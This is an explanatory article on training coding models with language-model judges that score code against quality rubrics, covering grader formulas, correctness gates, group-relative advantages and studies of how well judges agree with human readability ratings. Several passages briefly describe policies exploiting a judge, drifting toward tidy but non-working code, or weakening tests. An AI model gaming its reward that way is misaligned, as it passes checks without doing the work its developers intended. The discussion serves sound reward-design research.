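# Language-model judges with code-quality rubrics as training graders

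## How a model's verdict on code quality becomes a training reward

Language models that write code learn much of that skill through reinforcement learning. The model writes a program, an automatic procedure scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring programs more likely in future. The score usually comes from tests, which run the code and compare its output with the expected output. Tests measure whether code works, but not whether another programmer could understand it or change it later, so some developers add a second language model that scores the code against a written list of quality criteria. Training then pushes the first model to raise that score too.

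Even very small programs can show what tests leave out. Both functions below take a list of exam marks and a pass mark, and return the average of the marks at or above the pass mark, or 0 if there are none.

```python
def average_passing_mark(marks, pass_mark):
    passing = [mark for mark in marks if mark >= pass_mark]
    if not passing:
        return 0
    return sum(passing) / len(passing)
```

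```python
def average_passing_mark(marks, pass_mark):
    t, n, flag = 0, 0, False
    for i in range(len(marks)):
        if not marks[i] < pass_mark:
            t = t + marks[i]
            n = n + 1
            flag = True
        else:
            t = t + 0
    if flag == True:
        if n > 0:
            return t / n
    return 0
```

Both functions return 70 for the marks 40, 60 and 80 with a pass mark of 50, and 0 for an empty list. A reward that depends only on tests is therefore the same for both, although the second has one-letter names, a branch that adds zero and a flag that duplicates a counter.

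Readability is how easily a person can understand code as written, and the second function is less readable. Maintainability is how easily someone can later correct, extend or change the code. If the school decides to report the median passing mark instead of the average, the programmer only has to change the last line of the first function. The second function never collects the passing marks in one place, so the programmer has to rework the loop. The two properties usually go together, but not always. A program that spells out the pass mark as 50 in a dozen files may be readable in each of them, but whoever raises the pass mark has to change it in every file.

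Five terms name the parts of the training set-up:

- The *policy* is the model in training, which writes the code.
- The *judge* is a language model that scores code another model wrote. Developers either prompt a general model for this job or train one specially.
- The *rubric* is the written list of criteria that the judge applies, often with a weight for each.
- The *grader* is the whole scoring procedure: the judge, the rubric, any tests, and the rule that combines their results into one number.
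- The *reward* is that number, which reinforcement learning trains the policy to increase.

The distinction between judge and grader matters because two teams using the same judge and rubric can train quite different policies if one averages the judge's score with the test result and the other gives no reward to code that fails the tests.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares sources of reward by how easily they scale, how much of the user's intent they capture, and how well they hold up once a policy trains against them. Tests scale easily and are fairly robust, but they capture little of the user's intent. Expert human review captures a great deal and is hard to fool, but it is too expensive to use on every program in a training run. A language-model judge scales and captures more than tests do, but a sufficiently strong policy can learn to exploit it. Adding a judge to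 the tests therefore captures more of the user's intent but makes the reward somewhat less robust.

### Where rubric rewards came from

Rubric rewards have several origins. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, traces them to the prompts that researchers wrote for language-model judges. These prompts grew from one general instruction into separate criteria for each aspect of quality, and eventually for each question. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, came with criteria that physicians had written for each conversation. Safety researchers had meanwhile derived rewards from written principles in methods such as Constitutional AI, partly because editing a list of principles is much easier than collecting new human preferences whenever the policy on a topic changes.

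The basic method and its name come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Scale AI. The team assembled about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 scientific ones. For each prompt, a strong language model read a reference answer, wrote between 7 and 20 criteria, and labeled each by importance. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, produced 16 answers to every prompt, and GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, scored them against the rubric. The trained policy did better than one whose judge had rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond result is more reliable because multiple-choice questions have an answer key, whereas GPT-4o-mini scored the HealthBench answers as well as the training answers.

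None of this involved code. Gunjal and colleagues offered rubrics for fields without automatic checks, and counted programming among the fields that already had them. They also pointed out that a test-based reward is a special case of their method, in which the rubric has one criterion, "passes the tests", and a program replaces the judge. Code quality falls between the two cases because a program can check only part of what matters. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, covers several such mixtures in other fields and concludes that rubric rewards complement automatic checks rather than merely replacing them.

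### A style guide for everything or a rubric for each task

The simplest rubric is a general style guide that applies to every program. People can write it once, debate it and test it on examples before training starts. *Trace2Eval* (2026), a method for evaluating coding agents (models that work through a task in many steps, with tools), is a careful example. Experts confirmed 11 dimensions covering accuracy, code quality and user experience, and described what earns 0, 1 or 2 points on each. Disagreements between the judge and human raters led to more precise instructions for the judge about evidence and borderline cases. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes another fixed rubric, with percentage weights that people chose, such as 25% for "strategic value". The judge applies it to an agent's trajectory, the full record of its steps, so it grades how the agent worked more than the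 finished code.

The case against general rubrics is that they miss what a particular task demands. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics specific to each prompt. *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds on 230 student programming submissions, 80 from a Java exam and 150 from a practice site for algorithms. Question-specific rubrics brought the model's grades substantially closer to those of human graders.

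That result applies only partly to code quality. The comparison was meant to assess a student's logic, and the items in the Java rubric are steps that a general rubric cannot contain, such as opening the file, skipping the header line and closing the file at the end. A general rubric probably loses less for readability, because "names are clear" means much the same in every program. It loses more for maintainability, because the criterion that matters may be that the new code should call a date parser the project already has, which no general style guide could mention.

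Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, get at such knowledge by sending an agent into the repository, the project's full collection of files, before any grading happens. The agent reads the relevant code and writes a rubric for the task at hand, under four headings:

- whether the edits are small, local and sufficient (4 to 8 items);
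- whether the patch does what the issue description requires (3 to 6);
- whether it avoids weakened tests, mass renaming and other bad practice (3 to 6);
- whether it should behave properly when it runs (3 to 6).

Each item has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, for nice-to-have, important and must-have.

They used these rubrics to choose among finished patches, not to train a policy, but selection is still a fair test of the rubric scores as a training signal. A model wrote 16 patches for each of 500 real software issues, and the highest-scoring patch was submitted as the answer. When the weaker of two models wrote the patches, random selection solved 22.6% of the issues, a judge without a rubric solved 37.1%, and selection with the rubric solved 40.6%. Perfect selection would have solved 51.4%.

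The patches that passed all the tests and still got a low rubric score are more telling for code quality. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the criteria that such patches failed. It classed 54% as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case, and 46% as not useful, for instance because the criterion required one particular fix or repeated another criterion. The exact split deserves little weight, since a language model did the sorting on a sample of 100 issues. But even patches written by the projects' human developers sometimes lost points because the rubric was too specific about where the edit should go. An overly specific rubric is a nuisance when ranking patches, but as a training reward it would teach the policy to write the solution the rubric's author had in mind.

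Who writes the rubric may matter less than whether the writer has a reference answer. In a further experiment on HealthBench, Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy on physicians' rubrics and another on rubrics that a model wrote using a reference answer. The policies scored 34.8% and 35.9%, respectively. When the model wrote its rubrics without a reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%. For code, the equivalent of a reference answer would be a good existing solution or the repository itself. Some developers rely instead on the people who know the code best. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which open-source maintainers set the standard for their own projects.

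### Yes or no, a scale, or a comparison

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies of language-model judges in software engineering, 27 of them on judging generated code. In pointwise judging, the model scores one candidate by itself. In pairwise judging it compares two, and in listwise judging it ranks several. Each can be done with or without a reference solution.

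Pointwise judging with yes/no criteria is the most common choice in the rubric work described so far. A yes/no verdict is easy to audit because a person can check it against the code and the criterion. But it doesn't show how badly the code fails. A function with one variable named `tmp` and a function with only single-letter variable names might both fail "names are clear" and score zero.

*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) shows mathematically how yes/no verdicts lose information about quality. It assumes that each verdict depends on a hidden score and is yes when that score exceeds a cutoff. If every score moves proportionally further from the cutoff, on whichever side it already is, the answers differ more in quality but the verdicts stay the same. Cole constructed 14 such changes from one judge's scores on mathematics and science answers. None of them affected the yes/no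 verdicts, but all were detectable once there was a third grade. Cole recommends at least three grades: 0 for not met, 0.5 for partly met and 1 for fully met. The paper doesn't establish that a policy trained on three grades writes better answers, and its statistical model didn't fit the HealthBench data at all.

A five-point scale keeps more detail. *Judging the Judges* (2026) preserves still more by averaging the digits from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of taking the single digit the judge outputs. A judge split evenly between 3 and 4 then yields 3.5. With this averaging, a wider scale brought no benefit, and results on a subset of HealthBench were nearly the same with five points (0.263) as with seven (0.254).

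Pairwise comparison avoids having to define what a score of "4" means. The judge gets two programs and has to pick one, even when they are close. *EvoRS* (2026) lists the forms in which the result can enter training: a winner's label, a probability of preference, or a win rate, which is the share of its comparisons that an answer wins. Comparing every pair takes 6 judgments for 4 answers and 120 for 16. The results can also be circular, with the first program beating the second, the second beating the third, and the third beating the first. A win rate doesn't show whether the programs are all good or all bad, but the most common training method discards that information anyway because it compares answers only with one another.

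Gunjal and colleagues describe two ways to get one score from a rubric with several criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides each criterion separately and a formula combines the results. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric, including importance labels, and returns a single rating. Implicit aggregation gave their strongest results, and they found fixed weights somewhat brittle. However, a single rating doesn't show which criterion lowered the score. This matters for code because a team whose policy starts writing odd code will want to know which part of the rubric is responsible.

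### The judge and the material it receives

A prompted judge is a general language model with the rubric in its instructions. The alternative is a reward model, which developers train to score answers by showing it many pairs with the better one labelled. Wolfe sets out the case against reward models: they need a lot of preference data, they combine every aspect of quality into a single label, and they tend to pick up accidental features of the data, such as length. A team that changes its mind about code comments can edit a rubric in a minute, but a reward model trained on the old preferences will keep applying them. Reward models can score aspects of quality separately, however. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained a family of reward models for code that can score five separate criteria, one of which combines readability and maintainability.

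The two approaches can also be combined, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, which deals with questions about images. They found that language models of moderate size often struggle to follow a long rubric and return well-formed output, so they trained the judge before using it, rewarding it for agreeing with the median verdict of several stronger models. The judge still applied a written rubric, and on held-out examples it matched the reference verdicts on 95.0% of criteria.

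A judge can assess only what is visible in the material it receives. A single function is enough to assess names and needless branches. A diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes, also shows whether the change is larger than necessary. Neither reveals duplication if the original code is in another file. *Training Against Slop* (2026), an account by the company Cosine of how it trained its own coding model, describes a function that looks faultless in isolation but repeats something already in the codebase. Cosine therefore grades edits inside a reconstruction of the surrounding codebase. Other qualities appear only when the program runs. In *Trace2Eval*, the source code is enough to assess seven of the eleven dimensions, but the other four, including the interface, require evidence from running the program.

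Giving the judge more material usually helps, with exceptions. The Qwen Team built a judge that explores a repository and decides whether a task's tests match its written instructions. They measured its agreement with human labels by F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Adding worked examples and the original human fix raised F1 from 75.0 to 81.2. On the easier question of whether the instructions were clear, the same additions lowered F1 from 93.8 to 90.8. Raghavendra and colleagues give their judge the issue, the rubric and the final patch, but withhold the policy's intermediate reasoning because earlier work found that it can unduly sway a verdict. Their judge learns about the repository only through the rubric, so each judgment takes little compute. But if the agent that wrote the rubric overlooked relevant code, such as an existing date parser, the judge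 cannot find it.

### An example: Harbor's Reward Kit

Harbor is a framework that runs agents on tasks inside containers and grades the results. Its grading package, which Harbor's *Reward Kit* documents, has a published format for graders, and most of the choices above appear in it as lines in a configuration file. A rubric for the exam-marks function might look like this:

```toml
[judge]
judge = "provider/model-name"
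files = ["/app/marks.py"]

[[criterion]]
description = "Names make clear what each value holds"
type = "binary"
weight = 2.0

[[criterion]]
description = "Each function has one task"
type = "binary"
weight = 2.0

[[criterion]]
description = "There is no needless code"
type = "binary"

[scoring]
aggregation = "weighted-mean"
```

The first block names the judge and the files that go into its prompt. The prompt can also include the policy's trajectory. The judge can be a plain model or an agent. An agent can explore the file system and run commands, but it is slower and costs more. Each criterion has a type and a weight that defaults to 1.

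According to *Judge Criteria*, Harbor's reference page for the format, the package converts every verdict to a number between 0 and 1. A yes becomes 1 and a no becomes 0. A rating on a scale becomes (rating − 1) / (points − 1), so 4 out of 5 becomes 0.75 and the lowest rating becomes 0. The package rescales a number between a minimum and a maximum the same way. Harbor's sample rubric has a yes/no criterion for correctness, a five-point criterion for readability with weight 2, and a figure from 0 to 100 for test coverage. Correct code with a readability rating of 4 and a coverage figure of 80 would get a weighted average of (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.8) / 4, or about 0.83.

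Some of the smaller settings matter more in training than in a one-off evaluation. By default, the judge handles all criteria in a single call. In "individual" mode, it makes a separate call for each criterion, which costs more and may change the results. Pathak and colleagues built graders of both kinds and present the choice as a way for instructors to control how strict the grading is. If a call to the judge times out, Reward Kit records the affected criteria as 0 and logs an error. Someone reading an evaluation report can see from the error message why the score is 0, but nobody reads the message in a training loop, so the policy's good code is scored like bad code.

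A second file records the verdict on every criterion and the judge's reasoning. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, which describes a similar library, gives the lack of such records as one reason for a standard format, because teams that each wrote their own conditions and weighted averages had no consistent way to find out which criterion had caused a low reward.

### The score and the correctness gate

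For a grader with yes/no criteria and tests, the score s of a program is

s = g × Σ(w_k c_k) / Σ w_k

Here c_k is the judge's verdict on criterion k, 1 if the code meets it and 0 if it does not, and w_k is the criterion's weight. The fraction is the weighted share of the rubric that the code satisfies. Gunjal and colleagues use the same formula for explicit aggregation, and Raghavendra and colleagues use it for patches. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the result between 0 and 1, so a task with twenty criteria does not count for more than a task with five.

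The factor g, the correctness gate, is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, so a failing program gets no quality reward, however well written it is.

Some graders have no gate by default. When a Reward Kit folder contains both tests and a judge, for example, the package averages their scores. With equal weights, a program that fails its tests but meets every criterion in the rubric gets (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as a working program that meets none. If the author doubles the judge's weight, the broken program gets 0.67 and ranks above a working program that satisfies 40% of the rubric, which gets 0.6. Reward Kit has stricter settings, including one that sets the total to 0 when any part fails, but none of its six modes multiplies one score by another. The simplest way to implement the formula is to have the package write correctness and quality as separate scores and multiply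 them in the training code.

One flaw in the formula is that a program that passes every test but meets no criterion scores 0, the same as one that does not run. The developer can fix this by reserving part of the reward for passing the tests, for example by replacing the fraction q with 0.5 + 0.5q inside the gate. Working code then scores at least 0.5.

Another option is to soften the gate by rewarding the fraction of tests passed instead of requiring a program to pass them all. The policy could then still learn from hard problems where no program passes every test. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) reports controlled experiments on this idea, without a judge, in which partial credit did not reliably produce better final models than all-or-nothing scoring. The fraction of tests passed was a poor measure of how close a program was to being correct,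 and partly correct programs for the same problem often led to policy updates that cancelled each other out. These results favour a hard gate, at least for correctness.

A gate that gives the quality reward only to programs that pass their tests can withhold it from good code when a test is wrong. The Qwen Team found tests in their training data that required the output to reproduce a typo from the original project. A clear, correct program fails such a test and also loses its entire quality reward.

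Gates can also apply to individual criteria within the rubric. Yu and colleagues mark some criteria as essential, and the whole reward drops to 0 if the answer fails one of these or only partly meets two. This prevents good scores on minor criteria from making up for a serious fault. Cosine subtracts penalties for unnecessary complexity, duplication and dead code, even when the edit works. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the model behind a widely used code editor, describes a reward that depends on correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles, with additional rewards for coding style. The report doesn't give the rule for combining them.

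### From the score to the update

A score of 0.6 means little until there is something to compare it with. In group-relative training, or GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, the comparison is with the policy's other answers to the same prompt. The policy writes several programs for one task, the grader scores each of them, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

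advantage = (s − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's scores are. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to generate that program in future and a negative one less likely, in proportion to the advantage's size.

Suppose the policy writes four programs for one task, and the grader uses the rubric above: clear names (weight 2), one task per function (2), no needless code (1). Program A meets all three criteria. B meets the first and third, and C only the second. D meets all three but fails its tests. With the gate, the mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.36.

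| Program | Criteria met | Tests | Score with gate | Advantage with gate | Score without gate | Advantage without gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all three | pass | 1.0 | 1.39 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| B | names, no needless code | pass | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.6 | −0.58 |
| C | one task per function | pass | 0.4 | −0.28 | 0.4 | −1.35 |
| D | all three | fail | 0 | −1.39 | 1.0 | 0.96 |

Without the gate, training reinforces D exactly as strongly as A. D's high score also lifts the group mean from 0.5 to 0.75, so training clearly discourages B, a working program with decent code, instead of mildly encouraging it. A policy trained on many such groups would drift towards writing tidy code that doesn't work.

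With tests alone, A, B and C would each have an advantage of 0.58 and D would have one of −1.73. Training would steer the policy away from D but would not favor A over C. If all four programs had passed, every score would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. A quality score makes the most difference in groups like this, which become more common as the policy gets better at passing tests.

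C passes its tests, but training still pushes the policy away from it because its score is below the group average. Under the variant that reserves half the reward for passing, the scores are 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, and C's advantage rises to 0.20. Which formula is better depends on how much the developer minds working code of poor quality, and it is easy to pick one without considering this.

The advantage is a single number for the whole program, and every token (a word fragment, the unit in which a language model writes) receives the same value. The judge may write a precise paragraph about one badly named variable, but none of that text reaches the policy. The policy can learn which features go with high scores only over many groups, and a feature that the judge favours by mistake is reinforced as strongly as one it favours rightly.

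Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in score into a large advantage, which matters particularly for quality scores. If four programs all pass and score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.84, perhaps because the judge leaned slightly towards a higher rating for the last, that program's advantage is 1.73. This is more than A earned for beating two untidy programs and a broken one. Cursor's researchers describe how small differences in behaviour get enormous weight when every attempt in the group is equally correct, and they leave the division out. Coarse verdicts offer some protection. With three yes/no criteria weighted 2, 2 and 1, two unequal scores differ by at least 0.2, while averaged ratings can differ by a hundredth.

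*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes the same change for a different reason, which is that the division gives some questions more weight than others depending on how varied their answers are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dropping the division has a drawback, because questions that the policy nearly always gets wrong then count for less. If one program in sixteen passes, its advantage under a plain test reward is 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it. If half the programs pass, each passing program's advantage is 1.0 with the division and 0.5 without it. The division is therefore useful for amplifying rare successes, but it also amplifies negligible differences in style, which is undesirable.

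Developers can also skip the reinforcement learning loop and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. DPO trains the policy on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The judge's scores determine the labels in each pair, with program A as the preferred answer and program C as the rejected one.

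## Rating studies of how closely judges agree with people

A judge's score can become an advantage in group-relative training or a label in DPO, and in both cases the policy learns to write code that the judge scores highly. To test how closely judges match developers, researchers have people and judges score the same code and measure how well the scores agree. Published results range from no relation to closer agreement than two people reach with each other. Much of this variation depends on how each study collected its human ratings and what it compared the judge with.

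### What the agreement figures mean

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from 0 for no such relation to 1 for a perfect one. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only their ranks. Neither shows whether one rater consistently scores higher than the other. If a developer gives three programs 1, 2 and 3 and a judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though they never give the same program the same score.

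Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters give the same verdict, after allowing for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a developer each call 80 of 100 functions readable, and their verdicts match on 74. If both had chosen their 80 at random, their verdicts would match on 68 on average. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or only about 0.19.

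Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, while plain kappa penalizes a 4 against a 5 as much as a 1 against a 5. In the usual quadratic form, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the ratings, so it is sixteen times as large for a four-point disagreement as for a one-point disagreement. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) compared a Llama model's ratings of 100 code review comments with those of two people, and reported both versions of kappa for its ten-point criteria, such as clarity. The weighted figures were substantially higher, as one would expect if most disagreements were small.

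Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 0 means agreement is no better than chance and a negative value means it is worse. For the generous judge with scores of 3, 4 and 5, alpha is about 0. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) gives the conventional labels of fair agreement for 0.21 to 0.40, moderate for 0.41 to 0.60, and substantial for 0.61 to 0.80.

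A judge that scores everything too high by the same amount does not affect group-relative training. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean, so scores of 3, 4 and 5 produce the same advantages as 1, 2 and 3. A constant offset matters only where the grader compares scores with a fixed value, such as a pass mark. A low alpha can therefore make a judge look worse than it would be as a training grader, so it helps to know whether the judge ranked the samples wrongly or only scored them all too high or too low.

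These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how closely people agree with each other. In the 2025 study, people who rated code summaries using written guidelines reached alphas between 0.56 and 0.81, depending on the criterion and the language. Agreement on readability is harder to reach. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), programmers did not agree consistently even after first assessing aspects of the code related to readability. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* found that up to a third of developers' evaluations in existing datasets contradicted themselves. No judge can match such ratings closely, so it is more useful to compare a judge's performance with how well one person predicts the others' ratings.

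### CoReEval's ten judges

The largest rating study of readability is CoReEval, which Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, built from three older datasets. It has 656 pieces of code:

- about 100 short Java snippets, which 120 computer science students had rated;
- about 360 snippets in Java, Python and CUDA (a language for graphics processors), with ratings from more than 5,000 developers;
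- 200 Java methods, each with ratings from nine computer science students.

Ten language models acted as judges. Four were large models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, and six had 7 billion parameters or fewer. Each gave a score from 0 to 20 with a short explanation, and the researchers converted the scores to the five-point scale the human raters had used. The researchers also varied the prompts and sampling settings, collecting over 1.4 million scores in total.

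The judges' scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.25 in Java, 0.02 in Python and 0.00 in CUDA. In Java, an older static model, which computes readability from features of the code's text and structure, reached 0.31. It probably had some advantage because its developers had worked with some of the same ratings. Even so, replacing it with one of these judges would not have improved agreement with people.

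Some of the weakness comes from averaging over ten judges of very different ability. On the five-point scale, Mistral Large's ratings differed from the human ratings by 0.56 points on average, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's by 0.86. As a group, the judges were also lenient, rating 65% of the code as readable, against 44% for people, who rated nearly half of it neutral. Leniency alone would cancel out in training, but the judges also ranked kinds of code differently from people. In Java, they rated ordinary code above unit tests, while people slightly preferred the tests.

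The near-zero figures for Python and CUDA could reflect either the language or the dataset, because all the code in those two languages came from a single dataset, the one with 5,000 raters. Ouédraogo and colleagues suggest that judges struggle with less familiar languages. That is plausible for CUDA but odd for Python, which is among the languages models handle best.

The study's most useful result for rubric writers comes from comparing two prompts. The standard prompt mentioned naming, structure, indentation, comments, complexity and overall clarity. The second listed six criteria that earlier research found developers care about, such as nesting, length and an understandable goal. The judges discussed the new criteria when given them. For ordinary Java code, the share of explanations that mentioned nesting rose from 12% to 85%. But their scores did not get closer to the human ones overall.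 The average error went from 0.98 to 1.00 points, falling slightly for Java tests and rising slightly for ordinary Java code. The judges also disagreed more with each other. An explanation that works through the rubric item by item is therefore weak evidence that the score is right.

### A fair human baseline

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the human ratings behind three studies of judges in software engineering, including CoReEval. For readability, it uses 124 Java methods from real projects, each rated by the nine students. The human standard is therefore what computer science students find readable, and an experienced maintainer might well judge the same methods differently.

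The nine students agreed only weakly with each other (alpha 0.23). Mistral Large, the best of the large judges in the original study, had an alpha of 0.28 with the students' median rating, so at face value it did better than the students.

The comparison is unfair because the judge was compared with the median of nine ratings, while the students were compared with each other. One student's rating reflects that student's tastes, mood and mistakes. The median smooths these out, so it is easier to predict.

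He and colleagues therefore tested the students the same way as the judge. For each method, they compared one student's rating with the median of the other eight. They repeated this for all nine students and computed one alpha over the 1,116 resulting pairs. This matched human baseline was 0.40, higher than the judge's 0.28, but with only 124 methods the difference was not statistically significant.

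A simple model shows why the baseline rises so much. If any two raters' scores correlate at r, one rater's score correlates with the average of k others at

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.23 and k = 8, this gives 0.40. The match with the measured figure is partly luck, since He and colleagues used alpha and medians, but the calculation shows that pooling ratings can raise a figure from 0.23 to 0.40 without anyone rating more accurately. Under the same model, a judge that perfectly reproduced the students' shared view would correlate with the average of all nine at about 0.85, which is the ceiling. A judge could therefore in principle do much better than the baseline of 0.40, which is the level of one ordinary student.

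He and colleagues then tested three frontier models and two techniques that combine several judgments. In CodeVisionary, several agents each write a report and then negotiate a score. SE-Jury merges verdicts from several judging strategies. Both ran on a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. The table gives alphas for all the code methods, for those where at least five of the nine students gave the median score, and for those where three or four did.

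| Compared with the students' median | All 124 | Closer agreement (59) | Partial agreement (56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One student (matched baseline) | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.17 | 0.37 | −0.16 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| SE-Jury | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.13 |

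The frontier models agreed with the students significantly less than one student did, and less than the much older Mistral Large did. A model that is better at programming is evidently not always better at predicting what students find readable. Some of the shortfall may come from scoring consistently more harshly or generously than the students, which alpha penalises but training would ignore.

The two combined methods did best, at or slightly above the level of one student. Since each merges several opinions, a panel of students would be a more natural comparison. Under the simple model above, the average of three students would correlate with the average of the other six at about 0.55, close to what CodeVisionary achieved. The combined methods' advantage did not extend to other tasks. SE-Jury's alpha was −0.04, against a human baseline of 0.78, when judging whether a commit message (a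 programmer's note on a change) explains the reason for the change.

He and colleagues also computed a summary score that gives more weight to items on which people agree, where 0 is random scoring and 1 is the level of agreement among people. On readability, GPT-5.4-mini by itself scored 0.99, CodeVisionary 1.13 and SE-Jury 1.09, with overlapping margins of error, so it is uncertain whether a panel improves on one call to the same model. The three frontier models scored between 0.85 and 0.88, despite their much worse alphas. Almost any judge that stays near the middle of the scale gets a high score on this dataset, because human agreement was barely distinguishable from random scoring. He and colleagues warn of this problem with a separate figure, which was 0.19 for readability and 2.30 for the content of Java code summaries.

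### Why judges seem to win on disputed items

Judges lag behind people on clear cases, but in published figures they often appear to beat people on cases where people disagree. Most of this apparent advantage comes from the way the comparison works, according to He and colleagues.

Part of GPT-4's apparent advantage over human raters comes from comparing it with their pooled ratings. Six people had rated 400 commit messages on how well each explained the reason for a change. On the 200 messages where the ratings differed by at least two points, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63 (alpha), while the raters' agreement with each other was only 0.40. However, a single rater's agreement with the median of the other five was 0.57. GPT-4's remaining lead of 0.06 was not statistically significant, and it fell to 0.03 when one group of raters determined which messages were disputed and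 a separate group supplied the ratings for the comparison. GPT-4 had a small but significant lead of 0.07 only when He and colleagues compared it with the raters individually.

The way the items were selected has a larger effect. An item counts as disputed because these raters happened to disagree about it, so their agreement on it is low by construction. The judge's score was not used to choose the item, so the selection does not lower the judge's agreement in the same way.

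On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the median human rating, while agreement among people was close to zero. He and colleagues tested whether this reflected skill by putting a person in the judge's place. They held out one of each summary's three human ratings as the "judge", called the summary disputed if the other two differed, and repeated the comparison. The human "judge" exceeded the human baseline by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo, tested on the same summaries against the same two ratings, exceeded it by 0.26 and 0.30. Since an ordinary rater can also beat the human baseline in this test, doing so doesn't show that a model is a better judge than a person.

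The same pattern appears in the readability data, on a very small scale. On the nine methods that students disagreed about most, Mistral Large was far above the matched baseline, but it had no advantage when compared directly with individual students.

### Higher agreement on narrower questions

Judges have done much better on some related tasks. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, two of the researchers assessed the 100 code review comments with a written scheme and settled their disagreements by discussion. The Llama model agreed with their final answers at a kappa of 1 on whether a comment was civil, 0.88 on its type and 0.82 on its nature.

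These kappas are much higher than the alphas of 0.17 to 0.19, even though the judge was Llama 3.1, a much older model than the three frontier models that He and colleagues tested. Kappa and alpha are different statistics, so the values are not exactly comparable, but the difference is more likely to come from the rating task than from the judge.

The high figures should also be read with some caution, because sorting comments into types is easier than deciding how readable a piece of code is. The two researchers had also settled their differences before the comparison, so the judge was compared with their consensus, much as Mistral Large was compared with the students' median. They knew their own scheme better than any outside developer would, and the figures don't measure how well a judge agrees with a team that has never seen it. But agreement with the rubric's author may be the right target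 for a company that writes its own rubric and wants the policy to follow it.

In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviews 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code and concludes that the evidence for judges' validity is weaker for quality than for correctness. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Kadam cites an analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 snippets, which tested a complexity score based on nesting and breaks in the flow of the code. The score correlated with how long people took to understand a snippet and how understandable they found it, but results were mixed on whether they understood it correctly. People may therefore rate code as understandable when they have misunderstood it, and a judge that matched their ratings perfectly would repeat those errors.

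### What could explain the gap

Vague scales are the most obvious possible cause of disagreement. Some rubrics, such as the one in Trace2Eval, have written anchors that describe what earns each score. The CoReEval judges received only a scale from "unreadable" to "highly readable", with no description of what separates a 9 from a 12. *Multilingual Code Evaluation with LLM as a Judge* (2026), a workshop study, covers readability, modularity, style, understandability and effort. It attributes people's conflicting judgments of such qualities to ambiguous guidelines, and its remedy is to give raters feedback from an AI system guided by a rubric. That may well make human ratings more consistent, but if raters see a model's assessment before they settle on a score, their later agreement with a model judge is no longer independent evidence.

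*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, goes further than anchors by breaking quality down into narrow yes/no items that a judge can check one at a time. Over 1,306 such verdicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 at a kappa of 0.75 and with GPT-5.4 at 0.84. When one judge graded the same 30 answers five times, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the items. Narrow items make judges consistent, but consistent judges can still disagree with people, since models with similar training may share the same mistakes.

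The CoReEval prompt experiment suggests that prompt wording can improve agreement only to a limited extent. Naming six criteria without describing the levels did not bring the judges' scores closer to people's. Showing the judges sample snippets with scores did not help either, with an average error of 1.08 points with the samples and 0.89 without. If anchors help, it is probably because they state in words what separates a 3 from a 4.

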